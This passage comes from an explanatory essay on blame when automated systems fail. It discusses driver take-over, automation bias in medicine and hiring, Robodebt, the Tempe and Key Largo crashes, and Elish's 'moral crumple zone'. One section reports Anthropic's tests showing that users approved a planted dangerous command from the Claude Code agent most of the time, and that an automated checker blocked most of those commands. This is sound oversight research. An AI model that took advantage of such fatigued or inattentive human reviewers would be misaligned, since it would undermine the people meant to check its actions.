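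Showing drivers what the car has detected might help them notice when it has missed something. Wang and colleagues tested displays that drew boxes around detected objects or showed the car's planned path. If a pedestrian had no box, the driver could see that the car had missed him. The boxes improved drivers' reported situation awareness, and higher awareness was associated with more successful take-overs. Showing the planned path increased drivers' trust in the car. But the type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A display that increases trust without helping people catch failures could make things worse by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of a warning without adequate checking.

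Another option is to keep the driver involved. George and colleagues asked 24 people to overtake traffic in a simulator while the car repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together. The driver could feel the automation's force on the wheel, and the automation could detect the driver's. In the other mode, only one of them steered at a time. People reacted much sooner when they steered together with the automation. But this requires them to keep steering, which removes much of the convenience of an automated car. The sample was small and young, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

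**A safe stop** requires nothing from the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a car to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to an alarm, normally after at least ten seconds. This protects people who are asleep or unconscious, whom a longer warning wouldn't help. But the car has to detect a problem before it can respond, so neither an alarm nor a safe stop helps in a silent failure. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that stops in its lane on a fast road creates the same hazard that caused the BlueCruise crashes, where vehicles were stationary on fast roads.

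None of these remedies deals well with both a driver who isn't ready and a car that doesn't detect its own failure. An independent system that brakes for obstacles could help, but it may miss the same obstacle. In San Antonio, automatic emergency braking didn't respond to the stopped car either.

### Is it fair to require drivers to intervene?

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Under this principle, drivers could still have a duty to catch silent failures. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment caught most of them, and people can have a duty to do something that they sometimes fail at despite trying hard. For example, a surgeon has a duty to remove all of a tumour, even though careful surgeons sometimes miss part of it.

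When a driver doesn't intervene because she missed a hazard, that is good evidence of carelessness if almost every careful driver would have noticed it. But if many careful drivers would have missed it too, we need to know more about what she was doing before we blame her.

The Philadelphia driver is an easy case, because she chose to drink and then drive, and research on vigilance doesn't excuse her. A harder case is a sober driver who has put her phone away and is watching the road. After an uneventful hour, her car steers towards a cyclist, and she realises this a second too late. By then she can't prevent the crash, and there is no obvious earlier mistake to blame her for. She did choose to switch the system on. But if that choice was wrong even for a careful driver on a suitable road, it is hard to see how the company could be right to sell the system for that use.

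It would be fairer to hold drivers to duties they can reliably fulfil. They can stay sober, put their phones away, learn what the car can't do and turn the automation off when they feel sleepy. Nobody can simply decide to stay fully alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the driving. Even drivers who try may not realise how little control they have. In George and colleagues' experiment, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of having enough control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

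Carmakers are in a better position to know. They can read decades of research on vigilance and test how many drivers notice when a car's system fails. A carmaker that relies on drivers to catch failures that give no warning can therefore foresee that some careful drivers will miss them, though not which drivers. Telling drivers in the manual to pay attention doesn't change this. Carmakers can no longer say that nobody has much experience with inattentive drivers, as the programmer who released an early computer worm could say about worms.

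After a crash, a careful driver and a careful carmaker could both have a good excuse, which would leave either a responsibility gap or bad luck. But the carmaker's excuse fails if it could have added better monitoring at a reasonable cost, or if its advertising encouraged people to treat the car as self-driving.

Courts had to divide responsibility between people and companies after the fatal crashes in Tempe, Arizona, and Key Largo, Florida. To do this well, they need to know where the driver was looking, what the automation was doing and when it gave a warning. Skores reports that no US federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during a crash, so a driver with a valid excuse may be unable to prove it.

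## Do people who review automated decisions catch the errors?

In several experiments, professionals who could examine the evidence for themselves did much worse when an AI system was wrong than they did without it. We might have expected such reviewers to catch far more mistakes than a driver, who may have only a second or two to notice that her car has failed. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of an X-ray, for example, can usually take longer, look again and ask a colleague.

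The usual explanation is automation bias, which can also make drivers trust a car that gives no warning. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) describes two mistakes this bias causes. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it.

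### Doctors with a mistaken machine

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. When the AI missed the cancer, the typical radiologist caught 39% of cancers, down from 71%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cases, which suggests that some of them missed the cancer because they didn't look carefully enough, rather than spotting it and deferring to the AI.

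Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still often miss them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was correct. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

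Training doctors about AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 24 percentage points lower.

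These experiments contain far more machine errors than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient suffers if a participant is careless. They show what happens when the machine is wrong, but that doesn't settle whether it does more harm than good. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held in practice, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time.

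So a hospital can have a good reason to use an AI system even if its doctors are bad at catching the system's mistakes. But the benefit to other patients doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for a cancer that both the system and the doctor missed.

### Recruiters with a biased machine

Reviewers can also overrule a machine often and still fail to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or repaid money in a game, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

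About a third of the participants chose on their own. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made participants discriminate against Italian applicants.

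Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and its bias still affected the results, so an inspector who took their frequent disagreement with it as a sign that the oversight was working would have been mistaken.

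Participants also had a financial reason not to correct the bias, since following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer may therefore know about a fault and not correct it because her employer doesn't reward her for doing so.

### Giving an AI agent permission

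Some AI agents ask their users for permission before they act. One is Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs software on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests and begin a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% figure doesn't show how often people approve without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. Someone who knows what she wants can easily tell whether a plan fits, whereas a single command may mean little to her.

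Anthropic also tested this more directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because most testers approved the command even early in a session.

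The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product, which now lets an automated checker, instead of the user, approve most actions. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Why a good reviewer might give up

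Suppose a bank's software makes one error in every 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct decisions. Few real reviewers would do this well. Over a million decisions, these would be her results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All decisions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

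Only 90 of her 10,089 flags are correct, less than 1%. If she reviews 100 decisions a day for 220 days a year, she will raise about 220 flags, of which about two will be correct. Her colleagues have to investigate every flag, and after a few months she and they may reasonably feel that flagging is pointless.

Even if the reviewer paid closer attention and caught every error, about 99% of her flags would still be false alarms, because correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones. For a larger share of her flags to be right, she would have to flag fewer correct decisions or review a set with a higher proportion of errors.

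This also makes the experiments harder to interpret. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so a radiologist who disagreed with the machine had a good chance of being right. With a reliable system, she would have much less reason to look for mistakes and might miss a larger share of them.

### Robodebt

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for a whole year. From 2015, under Robodebt, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this was higher than the income she had reported, the welfare agency appeared to have overpaid her.

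Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits, but the calculation spreads her $13,000 in earnings evenly over the whole year, at $500 a fortnight, so she gets a bill for money she was entitled to.

Before Robodebt, staff normally investigated a mismatch like this and could ask the employer for payslips. The new scheme removed most of that work. The agency told people to explain the difference themselves, and if they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, it used the average. This in effect made recipients responsible for checking the agency's calculations, with no training and sometimes no records. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes a Melbourne woman whose bank account the agency took $11,500 from without warning in 2017.

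In 2019 the government conceded in court that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It criticised senior officials, and it criticised Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet, for not asking why officials no longer thought it needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the criticism.

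The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five officials. The NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, according to Curtis' *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The NACC began an investigation in April 2025.

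The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people had not. Withnell had intentionally misled officials from another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

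Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution over these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts can't use key admissions people made during its investigation.

Anyone who understood Robodebt's simple calculation could see that it would produce wrong results for people with irregular work. The officials who ran the scheme therefore can't say, as the maker of Matthias's lift could, that they had no way to predict the failure, and at least some of them were to blame. On the definition used here, Robodebt didn't leave a responsibility gap, although it did leave a gap in public accountability.

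Still, investigators established little blame compared with the harm. They found that two people acted corruptly by misleading other officials, not by sending false bills to the public. The anti-corruption inquiry covered only particular events, so its findings don't show that the other four did nothing wrong. People may be to blame for much of the remaining harm even if no court or inquiry ever proves it.

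### Green's case against relying on human reviewers

Green thinks governments are wrong to rely on having a person check each decision as their main safeguard, though it is an obvious response to Robodebt. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get round this restriction by having someone sign each decision. Others insist that officials keep their discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, but Green found no policy that defines the term.

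He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. Letting officials overrule an algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will do so in the right cases. American judges, for example, often jail defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes lead people to trust an algorithm's wrong advice more.

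Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that can't change any decision. If the score can change decisions, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

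Human oversight also lets an agency take credit for an algorithm while avoiding blame for it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible, because they chose to use such an unreliable system.

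Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that any human reviewers improve the results. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. He thinks officials should improve a system or stop using it if they trust it so little that they expect to overrule it regularly.

Robodebt is a problem for this proposal because institutions did examine the scheme. Cabinet approved it and the Ombudsman investigated it, but officials misled people in both processes. Green could reply that his version requires agencies to publish their reasons, so outside lawyers and welfare groups might have noticed that the averaging was unlawful before the first letters went out. This is plausible, but only if the agency publishes an honest account.

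Some of his statements also go further than his evidence supports. An unreliable reviewer can still catch some errors, and he mentions a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. This is a reason to keep reviewers where they help, as long as nobody treats their presence as proof that the system is safe.

### When does review help?

Reviewers catch more errors when they know enough to recognise them and have independent evidence to check against. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up claims. They usually caught these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a reference to a feature that the patient's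 scan report didn't mention.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found something similar among radiologists looking at X-rays of children with brittle bones. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. These figures don't show how often they agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

Telling reviewers where to look can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each piece of advice, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models judged it to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.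 But the traffic light works only if the other models don't make the same mistake.

Another method is to have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results, and it addresses the problem in the mammogram study, where radiologists looked less carefully once the AI had found nothing. But it takes more of the reviewer's time, and employers often buy these systems to save that time.

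Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained that they got no feedback and little guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance. But practice alone may not be enough. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

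That article calls for tests of human oversight. An employer could run one by planting known errors among real decisions, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, and it might also keep them alert. If the bank planted 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions, almost half of the reviewer's flags would be correct, up from less than 1%. The bank would have to remove the planted errors before they affected any customers, and the reviewer would still find only one real error every few months.

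## Is it fair to blame the person who was meant to be watching?

In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a car with its automation switched on killed someone while the person in the driver's seat wasn't watching the road. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the woman in the car but not the company that employed her. In the Key Largo case, a jury held the driver mostly responsible but ordered the carmaker to pay $243 million.

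### The last six seconds in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and a camera facing her.

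| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
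| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It could have predicted this if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

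Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a crash after the delay, it would brake up to a set limit. If it couldn't, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

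The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she hadn't touched it.

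The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure allows for the fact that drivers coming round a bend don't usually look outside their own lane. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez had more time than that.

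Two seconds is less than the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, mostly in simulators. By the NTSB's figures for distance and braking, someone who noticed Herzberg at the end of the bend and took 2.7 seconds to brake hard would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph or less. A careful operator might therefore still have hit her, but she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

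### Uber's part in the crash

Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management.

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual. In autumn 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, put two people in each car.

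Uber's managers also had good reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators doing so in videos from cameras inside the cars, then dismissed nine and retrained the rest. They caught this many even though they rarely looked at the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash.

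By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These changes show that Uber had other options earlier, though they don't prove that it was wrong not to use them.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk management, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB says explicitly that it doesn't assign fault, so these findings don't rank who was most to blame.

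Bruce Landsberg, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, said the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". If he is right, Uber's managers could foresee as much as we require of a drunk driver before we blame him for a crash.

### Why only the operator faced charges

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so he passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but didn't give her reasons. She returned the case to the first prosecutor's office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

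The letter leaves open whether anyone at Uber was morally to blame. A manager may have been careless without committing a crime, and the decisions about braking, staffing and supervision may have involved many people. Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family doesn't establish who was at fault either.

In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV, a television station. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. The court could reduce her conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Because she accepted a plea deal, no jury decided how much she was to blame.

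### Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road the whole time. He settled separately with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Autopilot's design was defective mainly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. They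 also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted. But he testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Tesla replied that it warns drivers to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and that McGee was also speeding.

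In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums that Tesla must pay:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

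The compensation comes to $42.6 million. If this is 33% of the whole loss, the whole loss is about $129 million, and the other $86 million or so is McGee's share, which Tesla doesn't have to pay. The split would have mattered even more if McGee had been the one injured, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would get nothing from Tesla.

Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, so the jury didn't reduce them to 33%. Tesla argued that it deserved no punishment because it had not shown reckless disregard for human life, and that McGee alone was to blame. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

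Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because it thinks the law shouldn't require carmakers to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible".

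Whatever its merits in law, this is a weak argument about blame. Suppose a man lends his car to an obviously drunk friend, and the friend kills someone. A jury might hold the friend mostly responsible, but the lender still did something seriously wrong. The percentages a jury assigns divide the cost of the harm but don't measure how badly each person behaved. Tesla's claim that it wasn't reckless is more relevant, because it is about what Tesla did.

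### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can have a similar function. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. This can happen by accident or by design.

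One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency water couldn't get through, because two days earlier a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

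Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on false information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

Her idea is that the operator had too little control to deserve so much of the blame, and that blaming the operator draws attention away from people who had as much control or more. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

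Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, but Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and at least two seconds to react. The operators were trying to do their job and misread the situation, whereas Vasquez wasn't watching, and it is fair to blame her for that.

The second claim fits Tempe much better. Vasquez, the only person convicted of a crime, had no say in whether the car could brake by itself, how many people sat in it or whether anyone checked the videos. Blaming her for not watching the road doesn't settle who should have prevented those problems.

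In the Key Largo case, Tesla argued that McGee deserved all of the blame. If the jury had agreed, the result would have looked more like a moral crumple zone. McGee wasn't a defendant, so jurors could have blamed him entirely and he would have lost nothing more in that trial. They gave him most of the responsibility but still examined Tesla's choices. McGee also had plenty of control, since he could have kept his eyes on the road and left the phone on the floor.

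### When is a duty to watch fair?

It is fair to blame someone for not watching only if it was fair to give them the job. At a minimum, they need the ability to do it, enough training, honest information about the machine, and time to act.

| | Vasquez | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | She could see the road and brake, but monitoring is a task that people do badly | Much the same |
| Training | At least three weeks, including practice with moving dummies that stood in for pedestrians | Warnings to watch the road and keep his hands on the wheel |
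| Honest information | Her training covered the system's limits, but the car gave no alert when it held back braking | The same warnings, but also a name that suggested the car could drive itself |
| Time | Two to four seconds | As much as any driver has to stop at a stop sign, if he had been looking |

**Ability** is the hardest condition to meet, because there is evidence that people who monitor reliable machines become less vigilant. A company can make the task easier by shortening shifts or adding a colleague. Uber allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours a day and required a break after at most four and a half hours. It later limited their time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. However, even a bored operator is able to refrain from watching television while on duty.

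Training can't make up for a badly designed task. Vasquez had practised spotting people who cross outside crosswalks, and she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. That experience may have made her less careful, because the car had handled the route so often before.

Honest information matters most in McGee's case. If he thought the car would brake for obstacles, he didn't understand how dangerous it was to look away. That would be a good excuse if nobody had told him to keep watching, but Tesla had. Still, a company that calls its product "Autopilot" can't expect its warnings to cancel the impression the name gives. The mixed message makes McGee somewhat less to blame and Tesla more so.

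A person who is paying attention must have enough **time** to react. Vasquez's duty in Tempe was to watch the road, so the relevant time is how long Herzberg was visible. If her only duty had been to respond to alarms, she would have had a complete excuse, because the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

### What if the person agreed to watch?

Someone might object that these conditions are too generous to people like Vasquez. She took a paid job that was mostly watching the road, and other people's safety depended on her doing it. Uber had told her that phones were forbidden, and using one while driving was grounds for dismissal. On this view, someone who accepts a task and then ignores it is to blame for what follows, however boring the task is.

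This seems right about Vasquez. She had put her phone in place before the drive, and the show was already streaming when the car reached a public road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which might suggest she couldn't help it, but boredom during the trip can't explain a choice she made before it began. Like the drunk driver, she did something earlier that made her unable to respond when it mattered.

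Her agreement doesn't excuse Uber, though. Suppose a shop leaves its till open all day and nobody counts the money. A cashier who steals from it is still a thief, but a manager who knows that other cashiers have stolen and still leaves it open is at fault too. Uber's managers knew that some operators used their phones, and they chose to rely on one operator whom they hardly ever checked.

Agreement also counts for less when the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Vasquez could understand a rule against phones, but someone applying for her job may not have been able to know how hard it is to stay alert while a car drives itself round the same loop night after night. Uber was in a better position to find out.

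If Vasquez had been watching the road but had noticed Herzberg a second too late, prosecuting her would have made her a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense. Uber would still have switched off Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second operator and neglected the videos, and its managers would have been just as much to blame for those decisions.

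## Do responsibility gaps exist at all?

In Tempe, Key Largo and Robodebt, at least one person was to blame for the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue more generally that there are no responsibility gaps. When a machine causes harm, they say, either it was an accident and blame isn't fitting, or blame is fitting and falls indirectly on the people behind the machine.

### Accident or indirect blame

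Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that something terrible can happen without anyone being to blame, because everyone involved may have a justification, an excuse or an exemption. Once we have checked for these, some apparent responsibility gaps turn out to be accidents. People often skip this check and assume that someone must be to blame.

In other cases, people look for blame in the wrong place. The drunk driver is to blame because of his own earlier choice, but sometimes the earlier choice was somebody else's. If a man sabotages his neighbour's car and she crashes, he is indirectly to blame even though she was driving.

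Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to machines by separating operators from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker after safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, because the safety measures weren't their job, so the enablers are to blame. A fully self-driving car has no operator, but if its engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame for a crash miles away.

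Some people worry that companies could use machines to escape blame. The reply is that anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so. This doesn't cover most companies that profit from a risky machine, because they aren't trying to escape blame. They are to blame only if they took a risk they shouldn't have taken.

Indirect blame therefore requires an earlier wrong. Gong (2025) holds that in every supposed gap, someone voluntarily did something that led to the loss of control and expected to benefit from it, and proposes giving that person most of the responsibility. Such a person probably exists in most cases, but may have done nothing wrong. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system because it finds more cancers than doctors do gives up some control and expects to benefit, but it does nothing wrong by buying the system.

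*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* concludes that hospital doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whether or not they use an opaque AI system. If they use it, they lose insight into how it reaches a diagnosis, and if they refuse, they are left with ordinary human error and bias. But it is hard to see how unavoidable ignorance can be culpable. If the doctors chose sensibly between two imperfect options, a missed cancer looks more like an accident than something to blame them for.

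Sparrow's aircraft is the hardest case to describe as an accident, because it bombed the surrendering soldiers deliberately. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people who find blame fitting here are imagining a human pilot, which they call the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that doesn't grasp moral reasons is more like a young child. A toddler may also have a reason for pushing another down the stairs, such as wanting a toy, but nobody concludes that someone must be guilty of murder.

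### Is the idea of a gap incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that responsibility gaps are impossible:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.
4. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but it is impossible to attribute it to anyone.
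5. So there can't be any responsibility gaps.

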